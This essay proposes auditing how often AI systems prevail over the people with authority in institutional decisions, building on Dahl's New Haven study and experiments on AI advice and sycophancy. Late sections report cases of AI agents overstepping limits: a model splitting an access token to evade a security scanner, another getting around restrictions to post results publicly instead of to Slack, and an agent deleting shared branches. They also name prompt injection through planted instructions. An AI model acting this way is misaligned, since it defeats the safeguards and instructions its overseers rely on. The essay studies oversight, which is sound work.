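# Auditing who prevails when people and AI systems disagree in institutions

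## The question of who prevails, and what went wrong in New Haven

A decisional audit is a study that measures power in an institution by examining particular decisions and recording whose preference the institution adopted. An audit of AI would examine decisions in which the principal, the person or body with formal authority, wants one outcome and an AI system recommends or starts to carry out another. The system's option is called the AI preference, a term that implies nothing about whether the system wants anything. The method comes from political science, where Robert Dahl used it in the 1950s to study who held power in New Haven, Connecticut. Although it has been tested in studies of cities, applying it to AI is still a proposal, and no established audit of this kind seems to exist for AI systems. The New Haven study is useful here because its critics found where the method fails.

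Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues give one reason for such an audit in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, markets and cultures have stayed roughly responsive to human interests partly because they could not run without people. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, and firms needed workers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less, and the pressure to serve them weakens. This can happen without an AI rebellion or any single dramatic event, since each step can look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. Losses of human influence in one sphere can also speed losses in another. For instance, when an economy depends less on workers, governments have less reason to listen to them. The remedies proposed in the paper include ways to measure how much influence people still have. This is an argument about mechanisms, not an empirical finding,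 and it is hard to assess while so few relevant measurements exist.

Existing measurements tend to cover how much work AI systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, stated in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Even at face value, the figure measures who does the work, and laboratories with the same figure can differ widely in who prevails when people and the AI system disagree. Suppose an AI system leads 26% of the research in each of two hypothetical laboratories, and researchers in each disagree with the system's plan 40 times in a month. The researchers get their way 38 times in the first laboratory and three times in the second. The AI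 win rate, meaning the share of contested decisions in which the AI system's preference was adopted, is 5% in the first and 92.5% in the second.

### Dahl's test for a ruling elite

Dahl devised his test during a dispute over who runs American communities. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had concluded in 1953 that a small number of business leaders dominated Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills had argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a similar minority ran the country. Researchers in this tradition commonly asked informants who had a reputation for power, or assumed that people with money and position used them. Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, objected that a proponent can make such a claim virtually impossible to disprove. If a town's visible leaders do not look like a ruling elite, the proponent can suppose that a hidden group is behind them, and if that group turns out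 not to rule, that another is behind it. Dahl also found it "remarkable and indeed astounding", as quoted by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to examine an array of specific cases.

His own test has three conditions. The supposed elite must be a well-defined group. Its preferences must run against those of any other likely group on a fair sample of key political decisions. And its preferences must regularly prevail in those cases.

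Each condition prevents a form of cheating, whether deliberate or accidental. For example, an investigator who does not fix the group's membership beforehand can add whoever turns out to have won, and the elite will then win everything by definition. This is a milder form of the same problem as the regress of hidden leaders.

The most important requirement is that the group's preferences conflict with those of others, because a group's success is no evidence of power if everyone else wanted the same thing. Decisions on which the group has no opinion are no evidence either. The sample must also be fair, with no cases picked to suit an answer, and the decisions must be important, because winning many trivial ones does not show that a group rules. When no such sample exists, the hypothesis is untested rather than refuted, a distinction that critics of the New Haven study later emphasized.

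The condition requires regular success. A single famous victory is not enough, because any active group wins sometimes. The condition doesn't specify a percentage, so it leaves open whether winning 60% of contests would make a group a ruling elite.

Dahl's test for a ruling elite can be applied almost unchanged to an AI system. The auditor has to specify the model, the office it is used in and the permissions it has. The sample has to consist of decisions on which the system's recommendation differs from the principal's judgement, and the auditor counts how often the system's option is chosen. The auditor has an advantage over Dahl, who had to find out what businessmen had wanted, because an AI system's recommendation usually exists in writing. The disadvantage is that the principal may form a view only after reading the recommendation, which leaves no independent preference to compare with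 it.

### What Dahl found

Dahl (1961), in *Who Governs?*, applied the decisional approach to New Haven, a city of about 160,000 people in which the fifty largest property owners held nearly a third of the assessed value of all real estate. He wanted to know whether such inequality turned into control of the government. He and his assistants reconstructed decisions in three areas: party nominations for office, public education, and urban redevelopment, the federally financed programme under which cities bought, cleared and resold land that their leaders had defined as slums. Dahl counted a person as having direct influence if he successfully initiated or vetoed proposals. Only a small number of people did so in each area, and they were largely different people from one area to the next. Party leaders settled the nominations, Mayor Richard C. Lee and his appointees to the Board of Education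 were the most important figures in the school decisions, and Lee and his aides led redevelopment. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, calls this the "pluralist" conclusion. Dahl found that the leading businessmen, whom he labelled Economic Notables, were one group among many whose members now and then influenced policy. He considered whether they ruled in secret but rejected the idea, because none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed had hinted at such a group and several years of investigation had turned up no clue to it.

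### The choice of issues

Issue-selection bias is error caused by choosing issues for study that favour one answer about who has power. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff accuses Dahl of this bias, arguing that he picked the three areas arbitrarily, by their visibility and apparent importance in the city as a whole, and never asked business leaders or knowledgeable observers which issues they thought mattered.

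"Arbitrarily" is a little harsh, because Dahl had reasons. Schools took between a quarter and a third of all city spending, and redevelopment involved large sums of money and an obvious business interest. But the spending on schools suggests only that the issue matters to the city. The 1958 test requires an issue that matters to the suspected elite, and on which the elite wants something that others do not.

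Dahl isolated eight school decisions from 1953 to 1959, including an eye-testing programme, a programme against juvenile delinquency, new procedures for promoting teachers and proposals to spend more on school libraries. No Economic Notable took part in any of the eight, and only a handful of Social Notables (Dahl's label for the local upper class) did. Domhoff argues that they had no reason to. Most of them lived in the suburbs, which had their own school systems, and those who stayed in the city often paid for private schools. Dahl knew this, and wrote that their interest in the public schools was "ordinarily rather slight". As far as anyone can tell, the Economic Notables had no preference about matters such as eye tests, so their absence doesn't show that anyone defeated them.

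Suppose a group cares about only two decisions out of ten and wins both. An investigator who counts how often the group appears among the winners finds it in two cases of ten and calls it marginal, but counting only the decisions where it disagreed with someone would show that it won every time.

Business leaders did want to control school spending, as Dahl also noted, and the city set that spending elsewhere. A Board of Finance, appointed by the mayor and made up overwhelmingly of businessmen, recommended a tax rate that the elected aldermen could raise but not lower, and drew up departmental budgets that they could cut but not increase. Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools. This goes further than his evidence, which covers who sat on the board and what powers it had. He does not identify a budget on which the board and the mayor wanted different figures and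 the board won. By Dahl's standard, the hammerlock is a strong suspicion. Still, the place to look for a contest was the Board of Finance rather than the eight decisions.

Party nominations have a similar defect. Both parties required their leaders to live in the city, so most of the notables were not eligible for party office, which partly explains their absence from the list of leaders. Domhoff adds that a nomination settles who will hold a post, not which policy the city will follow. The choice of nominee is weak evidence about business power unless an investigator can show that another nominee would have governed differently.

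Choosing issues can hide the losers as well as the winners. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, observes that Black residents are almost absent from it, although most of the important issues that came to a head in the early 1960s, such as school busing and the integration of housing estates, concerned how the city treated them. (Some of these may not have been open to decision in the 1950s at all. Issues that someone keeps off the agenda are a separate difficulty.)

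### The decisions that people remembered

Visibility bias is error that arises because researchers are more likely to study decisions that are public, recorded or memorable. Domhoff's evidence for it comes from redevelopment, the one area where everybody agrees business had a lot at stake.

Dahl's main informants there were Lee and Edward Logue, who administered the programme. He began interviewing them in 1957, years after the events they were describing had begun. Magazines were then presenting New Haven as a model for the nation, and Lee hoped to become governor or senator. Lee told him that redevelopment had begun in February 1955 and that his team had started from scratch. The book accordingly portrays Lee, the mayor, as having to coax, bargain and threaten to win the support of reluctant business leaders.

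Domhoff's supplement, *More Details*, traces the written records back much earlier, to 1937 and 1938, when administrators at Yale University, the city's largest landowner, exchanged letters about housing research. In 1941 the City Plan Commission, led by a telephone company executive, hired the planner Maurice Rotival, a visiting professor at Yale, to draw up a plan for New Haven. His second report, in 1943, proposed rebuilding an area that included Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between the main campus and the medical school. In 1944 a report by the architect Douglas Orr recommended removing all housing from Oak Street and dividing the land among business, highways, and professional and university uses. Oak Street became the first clearance project about ten years later. The commission's minutes show business leaders taking an interest in the planning that no other group in the community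 took.

Domhoff looked just as hard for signs that senior Yale officials cared about these plans in the early 1940s and reports that he found none, an admission that makes the rest of the archival work easier to trust. When the commission asked Yale in 1941 about its plans for growth, the university replied that it had none. The case for Yale's influence therefore has to rest on the 1950s, when the university agreed to be the original bidder for the Oak Street land. Federal rules required a firm private bid, and Yale's president told Dahl that without this one the project would have "died aborning".

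The most telling documents are minutes of the New Haven Chamber of Commerce from November 1953. A week after Lee won the mayoralty, the chamber's leaders decided to ask him for a meeting to explain the whole programme and urge him to act on it. Five of its officers had lunch with him on 19 November, and Lee said he agreed entirely. Domhoff concedes that this does not prove the chamber caused the programme, but it does show that its leaders were eager, whereas Dahl's account depends on their having been hesitant.

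Dahl's own test yields nothing when applied to that lunch, because nobody at the table disagreed. The officers may have persuaded Lee, or he may have held the same view for years. He had worked for the chamber from 1939 to 1942 and had supported city planning as an alderman. Nobody wrote down what he thought on 18 November, so a later researcher cannot tell whether he deferred to the officers or already agreed with them. An audit of an AI system can do better, because it can record the principal's prior judgement, meaning what the principal would decide, before the recommendation appears.

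Better evidence comes from cases where the parties did want different things. Lee and Logue first had in mind a modest rebuilding of Church Street, the main street downtown. Logue told Dahl that the directors of the First New Haven National Bank were interested only if the city did the job "right", which meant on a much larger scale and with federal money, and the larger scheme went ahead. Harold Grabino, one of Logue's lawyers, told an assistant of Dahl's that the city would generally lease land in the project area rather than sell it. The bank wanted to own its site, and Grabino expected it to get its way. Dahl writes in his book that Logue himself drew the project's boundaries on a map late one night.

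These are real contests, and the bank prevailed in both, but a critic picked them out, so they are no fairer a sample than Dahl's. Yale lost at least one contest. It wanted to build its own housing on the Oak Street land, but a local developer and his partners stopped it by complaining to federal administrators that the bidding was rigged. The transcripts also complicate the charge of visibility bias. Logue's and Grabino's remarks were in Dahl's own files, so missing archives explain only part of what went wrong. The assistant who spoke to Grabino noted that Grabino sounded like a quotation from Hunter. Dahl's team had heard about the bank and gave it little weight.

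### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Dahl seldom answered his critics. Shortly before retiring, he said he had not wanted to spend his time that way and had perhaps done less of it than he should have. Baldwin, who reports the remark, suggests this reluctance may explain some later misunderstandings of Dahl's views. Dahl did review Domhoff's book on New Haven in 1979, and his former student Nelson Polsby responded in 1980. According to Domhoff, they accused him of leaving Jews and Italian Americans out of his picture of the local upper class. He answers that the city's social clubs had excluded both groups and that he had only described the clubs.

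The bad-tempered dispute raised a serious question about how to define the group. Dahl compared 231 families who had attended a debutante ball with his 238 Economic Notables and found 24 people on both lists, about a tenth of the Notables. Domhoff counted members of any of three social clubs as upper class, and by that definition 43% of the same 238 people qualified. The choice of definition changed the result by about a factor of four, which shows why Dahl's requirement of a well-defined group matters.

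Baldwin defends Dahl on method, arguing that the critics focused on one measure of influence, the initiating and vetoing of proposals, when *Who Governs?* uses six. He adds that they ignored the book's material on myths, beliefs and issues that never arise. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls Dahl's idea of power narrow, but it does not help much against Domhoff, because the businessmen did not care about the promotion of teachers, however many ways Dahl measured influence over it. The measure the critics focused on was also imprecise. *Power in New Haven* criticizes Dahl for never explaining what he meant by a veto.

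*Who Governs?* already contains a stronger reply. Dahl wrote that wherever scholars have alleged that a covert elite rules a city, they and the newspapers had little trouble uncovering it, so a long search that finds nothing should count as some evidence against one. Domhoff can answer that Grabino said the bank's support was necessary for anything done in the town. But Grabino was describing a bank that everybody had to satisfy, which is not quite a secret cabal, so both men could be right. Dahl's warning about infinite regress also applies to his critics, since they can always suppose that somebody made the real decision at an earlier meeting. Domhoff avoids this problem where he names the group and the date and cites the minutes.

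The two sides now disagree less about what happened than about how much it matters. Domhoff accepts that Lee and Logue did essential work in carrying out the programme, and says that they "governed" while the bank and Yale "ruled". He also reports that Douglas Rae, a later pluralist at Yale, deplores what redevelopment did to poor neighbourhoods but still thinks Dahl analysed it correctly. In *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan list among Dahl's key findings that public officials, rather than economic elites, made the major explicit decisions. But they call his testing of the pluralist model selective, and count among its assumptions the idea that decision outcomes indicate power.

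Stone and Whelan also doubt Domhoff's remedy. He concludes that the decisional method is rarely usable until enough time has passed for internal documents to become available. They warn that a paper trail is likely to be inadequate in local politics, where much rests on tacit understandings that leave little trace in formal sources. Archives correct the bias of interviews, but they underrepresent these understandings.

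Researchers can still find an elite by studying decisions if they look at decisions the elite cares about. Who Rules America?, Domhoff's website, reports that later studies of Atlanta, using decisions as well as reputations, found that Hunter had been right about that city.

### The same two errors in an audit of AI systems

In an invented example, an AI system at a city housing-benefit office recommends an outcome on each claim, and caseworkers decide. An audit team with limited time studies the disputed refusals because councillors and newspapers ask about them. Caseworkers read those files closely and reject the recommendation whenever they disagree with it, so the audit concludes that people are firmly in charge. But the same system also proposes which claims should get extra checks, and hardly anyone looks at its list. If the team never chose to study the extra checks, its conclusion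 about the office is wrong even though its finding about refusals is accurate.

Issue selection can just as easily overstate an AI system's influence. If an audit consists mostly of routine renewals, on which any caseworker would have reached the same answer unaided, it will find that the office adopted nearly every recommendation. The system will then look strong because nobody had a reason to disagree with it. New Haven's school decisions produced the opposite error, making a group look weak because it had no stake in them.

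The records would introduce visibility bias. When a caseworker rejects a recommendation and records a reason, an auditor can count the entry. But if a colleague meant to grant a claim and changed his mind after reading the recommendation to refuse it, his file shows only agreement, like the minutes of Lee's lunch. Earlier choices may not be recorded at all. Managers and a contractor may have decided which outcomes the system could recommend, and how sure it had to be, months before the first claim. The case log would start too late to include those decisions, just as Dahl's informants started the story of redevelopment too late, in 1955.

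Interviews may not fill the gap. The manager who bought the system is in a similar position to Lee, with a reputation that depends on the project and a practised account of how it went. If the office also uses the system to write its case notes, the auditors will be reconstructing each dispute from notes written by one of the parties.

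## What counts as a disagreement between a person and an AI system

To count disagreements, auditors need to know the set of options for each decision, the principal's prior judgement, the AI preference and the outcome. A decision is contested if the prior judgement and the AI preference are different options from the same set. The AI preference prevails if the outcome matches it, and the principal prevails if the outcome matches the prior judgement. When the set has more than two options, the outcome may match neither. For example, a caseworker in the invented housing-benefit office might want to grant a claim that the system recommends refusing, but end up asking the claimant for more documents.

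The contest rate is the share of an office's decisions that are contested. The AI win rate covers only those decisions.

Some AI systems recommend an option, while others give only a probability, which does not by itself meet the requirement of a single set of options. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets that include both kinds of system. If a system gives a 70% probability that a claim is fraudulent, and a caseworker has to grant or refuse the claim, the two cannot disagree until somebody decides whether 70% means granting or refusing. That person supplies part of the AI preference.

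Laboratory researchers already collect this kind of data with a procedure called the Judge-Advisor System. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, a person makes an initial prediction, sees the AI system's advice, and then makes a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the initial prediction matches the advice are no use for measuring reliance. As with Mayor Lee's lunch with the Chamber of Commerce, the outcome doesn't show whether one side influenced the other.

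In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicted whether university students would drop out. When the AI suggestion contradicted their first choice, they switched 42.9% of the time, which is the AI win rate. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which range from skin cancer to fake videos, people and AI systems disagreed in about 33% of cases. People adopted the system's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. Weighting these results by how often each situation arose gives an AI win rate of about 29%. Neither figure transfers to a benefit office, but the procedure works in experiments.

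### Recording the person's view first

If a principal states her view after reading a recommendation, the recommendation may already have influenced it. *First Impressions* (2026) compared the effects of AI summaries and user reviews on people's ratings. The summaries shifted ratings more when people saw them before the reviews than after, whereas the reviews had the same influence in either order. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists make estimates alone and then with AI advice. In their second estimates, they gave their own first estimates only slightly more weight than the advice, and the advice had more influence under time pressure. An auditor who asked for the "prior" judgement after the principal had read the recommendation would find too few disagreements.

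People also change their minds unprompted, so some changes might have nothing to do with the AI system. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, the odds that participants changed their first diagnosis were about 230 times higher after a contradicting recommendation than after a confirming one. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 61 to 865), but even at the lower end, spontaneous second thoughts could explain few of the changes that followed a contradicting recommendation.

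An easier method compares people who receive AI advice with a control group who do not. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used it in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, an experiment with 165 people on moral dilemmas. A simulated AI system that gave reasons shifted people's answers about as much as a unanimous human group did, and one that gave no reasons shifted them less. This method estimates the average shift but cannot identify which of a particular person's answers changed, so it cannot identify which decisions were contested.

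The experiment also suggests that people should write down their prior judgements in private. When participants heard six actors agree with one another, 56% of the answers they gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote on their own forms. With the simulated AI system, the figure was below 3%. A judgement that a caseworker announces at a team meeting may therefore reflect her colleagues' views more than her own.

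The form should allow "undecided" as an answer. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), mere access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. An undecided principal has no prior judgement, so the decision is not contested. Auditors should still count these cases, because if caseworkers are undecided on most claims, the system can settle those claims without anyone disagreeing with it.

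Asking people for a prior judgement may change what they do next. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose that accountants record an independent estimate before they see a model's output. They have not tested whether this improves judgement, and they warn that an initial error can become an anchor. Spillner and colleagues found that the odds of a switch fell by about 18% with each doubling of the time people spent on their first choice. They read this as a sign of attachment to that choice, though people who think for longer may also have better reasons. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who chose first were less likely to agree with the AI system. An audit that collects prior judgements may therefore understate how often the system prevails in ordinary work. An auditor could check this by collecting prior judgements for a random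 subset of cases and comparing how often the office follows recommendations with and without them.

### Keeping the person's view out of the system's input

People also influence AI systems. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to move towards a user's stated view, even when it is mistaken. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions and a statement endorsing an answer that the model had not chosen. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Some of these changes were improvements, because on half of the questions the model had first been wrong and the user suggested the right answer. The gap between these two models, which come from the same developer, means that auditors cannot apply a standard correction for sycophancy.

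Suppose a caseworker types that she is inclined to grant a claim, and the system then recommends granting it. The audit will record an agreement that her message may have caused. Removing her message is not enough, because other sources can have a stronger effect. When the prompt described the source of a suggestion as trustworthy, the two models adopted the suggestion 27% and 98% of the time, so a supervisor's opinion in the claim file could influence the recommendation more than anything the caseworker types. Telling the model that the user will never see its answer doesn't help either, because Shapira and colleagues found a similar shift when only an independent grader would see it. Instructions against sycophancy reduced the shift but also made models less responsive to reliable information, so an auditor who added them would be studying a different system from the one the office uses.

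Among the contested decisions, the audit would lose close cases first, because a slight hint can reverse a recommendation that was nearly a toss-up. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model changes its answer reflects both how far a claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. The problem may be worse for matters of discretion. The same paper describes research on 11 models that affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. Auditors who ran such a case twice with opposite hints would get two AI preferences, neither of them independent of the person.

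A person can also pressure the system after it makes a recommendation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2023 experiment in which challenging a model's answer with questions such as "Are you sure?" lowered the performance of all ten models tested. If a caseworker challenges a recommendation this way and accepts the revised one, the final log shows agreement even though she got her way. The first recommendation is therefore the AI preference to record, and the office has to save it when it is made because running the system again later may not reproduce it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a replayed run does not always repeat the original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the conditions.

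### Whose preference the system carries

In a stock-picking experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discussed them with an AI system, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies for which several rankings were defensible, and decided in advance which of the six possible rankings the system would argue for. When the system adapted its arguments to a participant's circumstances and values, the share of people who revised their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Those who revised moved towards a ranking that the researchers had assigned without regard to its merits. In the study by Venerina and colleagues, an assistant played recorded messages in a synthetic voice, so participants did not interact with an AI system.

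An audit would count many of these changes as wins for the AI, but the experimenters had chosen what the "AI" would recommend. The manager who writes the instructions for an office's AI system is in a similar position, as is the developer who trained it, although the developer may not have intended or known about a particular recommendation.

One product can combine both sources. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions by Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI model writes code and runs commands. Some of the classifier's instructions are the same for every customer. Customers can edit the rest, which cover the systems they trust and the kinds of action to block. When the classifier blocks a command, either Anthropic's preference or the customer's may have prevailed.

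The post also gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may take more initiative than the user would approve of, misjudge what the action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. Any of the four could lead to a contested decision in which the AI preference prevails, but who benefits would depend on the reason. An attacker would benefit if the agent followed planted instructions, while quite possibly nobody would benefit from an honest mistake.

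Auditors could separate some of these sources by changing one at a time. In the invented office, suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because a payslip is missing, and the caseworker would have granted it. The auditors run the file again without the manager's instruction to refuse incomplete claims. If the recommendation changes, the manager has prevailed over the caseworker through the system. If it stays the same, the cause may be the system's training or an error, which is harder to establish because auditors can't remove part of the training as easily as a line of instructions. No institution is known to use such a test.

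When an AI system prevails over a person, it is often really other people who have prevailed, which is a good reason to report AI wins by source. An exception is a recommendation that arises from an error or an unintended effect of training, because an institution that adopts it has adopted an outcome that no person chose.

### Which person is the principal

The caseworker in this example wanted to grant the claim, and her manager wanted strict treatment of missing documents. If the caseworker is the principal, the decision is contested and the AI's preference prevailed. If the manager is the principal, there was no disagreement. The claimant wanted the money and didn't get it, but is not a principal because claimants have no formal authority over the decision.

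Auditors have to decide whose preferences to compare with the system's before they count anything, for the same reason that Dahl wanted a well-defined group. For a particular decision, they can usually go by formal authority. The caseworker decides the claim, and the manager decides the rule about payslips, so an audit can examine both decisions, each with its own principal. The public's preferences need a separate measure, because claimants' wishes could count for less every year even in an office where managers always prevail over the system.

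The same division of authority exists in software. Claude Code users can choose a mode that sets how much the tool does without asking, but an organization's administrator can set a default mode for everyone or turn some modes off. A programmer who dislikes the result may have been overruled by the administrator.

One person's judgement may not represent that of others with the same authority. Berger and colleagues took cases where a person deciding without AI advice had disagreed with the AI system, and looked at what a second person, also without advice, decided. The second person chose the system's answer in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, or about 64% overall. So when a system prevails over one caseworker, its recommendation may match what most of her colleagues would have decided.

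A person may judge the same case differently from one day to the next. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, distinguish a person's true ranking of the options from the "noisy" ranking she produces on a given occasion. A prior judgement is a noisy ranking, so some contested decisions will reflect slips rather than settled differences of view. Auditors could estimate how many by giving the same caseworker the same file twice, some weeks apart, without a recommendation either time.

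### How the unit of decision changes the result

Claude Code can ask users to approve a plan for a piece of work, or ask permission to run a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. People therefore appear to have much more control if we count rejected plans than if we count rejected permission prompts.

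Both figures are rejection rates, not rates of disagreement, because nobody recorded what users wanted before they saw the plan or the prompt. If people reject only proposals they disagree with, the rejection rate equals the contest rate multiplied by the share of contests that people win. Users would reject 3% of commands if they disagreed with 3% and always got their way, or if they disagreed with 30% and gave way nine times in ten. They would reject 39% of plans if they disagreed with 39% and never gave way, or if they disagreed with 78% and gave way half the time. The figures do not even establish that people disagree more often with plans than with commands. Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which few people would disagree with.

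Even if auditors record prior judgements, the AI's win rate still depends on what they count as one disagreement. In an invented example, a programmer uses an AI agent for ten jobs, each with one plan and fifty commands. She disagrees with four of the plans and gets her way on one. She also disagrees with 20 of the 500 commands and gets her way on all of them. The AI's win rate is 75% for plans and zero for commands. Combining the two gives 12.5%, which mainly reflects how finely the software divides its work.

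Huang and colleagues give a usable rule for dividing work into units. A unit has a specified input, a distinct output and a criterion for accepting that output, and a new unit begins whenever the output or the criterion changes. In the housing office, copying the rent from a tenancy agreement would be one unit, since anyone can check it against the document. Deciding whether a lodger belongs to the household would be another, because it may require choosing between defensible readings of the rules. Two coders applied the rule to 20 constructed cases and agreed on the division in 19, though real files are likely to be messier.

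Auditors who use small units can still miss disagreements. In one incident that OpenAI reports, a security scanner blocked a model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two fragments and reassembled it while the program was running. OpenAI argues that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though the whole leads to a result that nobody would approve. An auditor who asked about each step separately might therefore find no disagreement. It is safest to fix the units in advance, include the whole task as one of them, and report each level separately.

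### Hard cases for the definition

Under this definition, the AI wins whenever a person adopts its preference, even if a good argument changed her mind. Good arguments are hard to tell apart from merely persuasive ones. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, written explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI to switch in 76.7% of disagreements where the system was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that the participants who started furthest from the system's ranking moved most towards it while judging its advice less correct. It is therefore better to count the outcome first and code the reason for the change separately.

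A person may also give way from fatigue, which produces the same outcome without any persuasion. This is realistic, since Anthropic found that people caught fewer planted dangerous commands as sessions went on. The definition covers this case if the person recorded a view beforehand. But a caseworker who is too tired to resist a recommendation may also be too tired to form a view, and if she writes "undecided", the case drops out of the contested group. An increase in undecided answers towards the end of the day would be a warning sign.

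Under a standing delegation, a person no longer judges individual cases. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. Delegations are often broader than they look, which weakens the argument that a person who delegates has exercised her authority and so chosen everything done under the delegation. According to Anthropic, a rule that allows any Python command is practically equivalent to allowing any command. Auditors can treat the delegation itself as a decision and ask whether the user wanted it before the software offered it. They can also show her a sample of the delegated cases, without revealing what the system did, and ask what she would have decided.

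When the system drafts the list of options, it may leave out the one the principal prefers. She should write down her choice in her own words before she sees the list. If her choice is not on the list, the decision is contested even though the system has not recommended any single option, and she loses unless she chooses an option outside it.

A person who loses in this sense is not necessarily worse off. Song and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has three possible routes and on one day in ten mistakenly ranks her second-best route first. If a map application offers her only the best and worst routes, she always picks the best. On the day of her mistake, an audit would record that Alice wanted one route and took another. That record would accurately reflect her judgement that day but not her lasting preference, so repeated judgements are useful where a lot depends on the answer.

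When an AI agent acts without asking, people have no recommendation to reject. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, had got around its access restrictions and posted them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which the instructions for the benchmark it was working on had specified. The definition clearly covers this case, because the instruction to use only Slack is a prior judgement, the action the model set out to take is the AI preference, and the two conflict. It is harder to say whose preference the action reflected. The people who wrote the benchmark's instructions chose GitHub, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they asked anyone to break through a restriction.

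Vaguer instructions are harder to classify. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. His instruction stated a goal but did not specify which branches to delete, so it is not a prior judgement about the deletion. Auditors could ask him afterwards which he had meant, but by then he would know what the agent had done, which could influence his answer.

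## Drawing a fair sample of contested decisions

No institution keeps a list of its disagreements with an AI system, and offices rarely record the prior judgements that would reveal them. Auditors therefore have to sample from all the decisions on which the system advises or acts, collect a prior judgement for each one, and keep the contested ones. Most of the decisions they sample will not be contested.

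The list auditors draw from is the sampling frame, and the chance that a given decision enters the sample is its inclusion probability. Inclusion probabilities may differ between decisions, as long as the auditors know them and none is zero. Survey researchers have used such designs for decades. Nobody is known to have used one to find disagreements between people and AI systems, so the design for a benefit office below is a proposal. The closest precedent is a study of lobbying.

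### Sampling issues through lobbyists

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, asked who wins and loses in US federal policy, but they had no list of policy issues to sample. Earlier research on lobbying had often relied on striking examples, or on issues that were well publicized or close to a final decision, though most issues never get that far. Little happened in four years on most of the issues the team followed, and a study of famous lobbying victories would have missed this.

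The team found issues through the lobbyists who worked on them. Organizations that lobby the federal government above a minimum level must file reports that list their issues. In the reports for 1996, two members of the team had counted 5,907 organizations and 49,518 mentions of issues. The team selected organizations at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to the number of issues it mentioned. They then asked a lobbyist at each organization about the most recent issue they had worked on. Many lobbyists offered a more interesting issue instead, and the interviewers steered them back to the most recent one. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade relations with China to a workers' compensation matter that depended on the definitions of "boat" and "ship".

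This is two-stage sampling, in which researchers draw groups and then draw cases within each group. A case's inclusion probability is the chance that its group is drawn multiplied by the chance that the case is then drawn from the group. An organization with 100 issues was 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with five, but each of its issues then had a one-in-100 chance of being drawn, instead of one in five. The two effects cancel, so every pairing of an organization with an issue has the same chance. An issue that 300 organizations work on can enter through any of them, which makes it about 300 times as likely to appear as an issue with only one. Baumgartner and colleagues wanted this because they were sampling what lobbyists do. A researcher who wanted each issue to count equally would have to divide its weight by the number of organizations working on it.

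The cancellation is only approximate. The weights came from reports for 1996, while the interviews took place between 1999 and 2002. The book's appendix describes weighting by the number of issues, but its opening chapter describes weighting by the number of reports, which would not cancel fully. A lobbyist's most recent issue is also likely to be one that takes months. Auditors who asked caseworkers about the claim on their desk would have the same problem, since a claim that takes six weeks is far more likely to be there when they ask than one that takes an hour.

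Some issues had little chance of entering the sample. Lawyers who bring lawsuits and engineers who deal with regulators often do not register as lobbyists, so the sample probably has too few issues that concern only a court or an agency. Of the 173 people the team approached, 98 (57%) gave an interview, and some of the others preferred not to discuss an issue while it was pending. A lobbyist with a secret project could also have named a different one. The team left out lobbyists for hire because it expected that they would need their clients' permission to talk.

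The biggest gap is in issues that matter to people who have no lobbyist. The 98 issues include a ban on selling bear organs but nothing about raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits. Baumgartner and colleagues rightly treat this as a finding about Washington, but it is also a limit of any sample that finds disputes through the people who conduct them. An audit that draws its cases through caseworkers will find their disagreements with the AI system but miss those that only claimants have.

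In an agency with many offices, auditors could sample in two stages. If they drew one office in ten and then one decision in 50 at each, every decision would have a one in 500 chance of being included. This would save work, but decisions in the same office share a manager and a set of instructions for the AI system, so 100 contested decisions from one office provide less information than 100 from across the agency.

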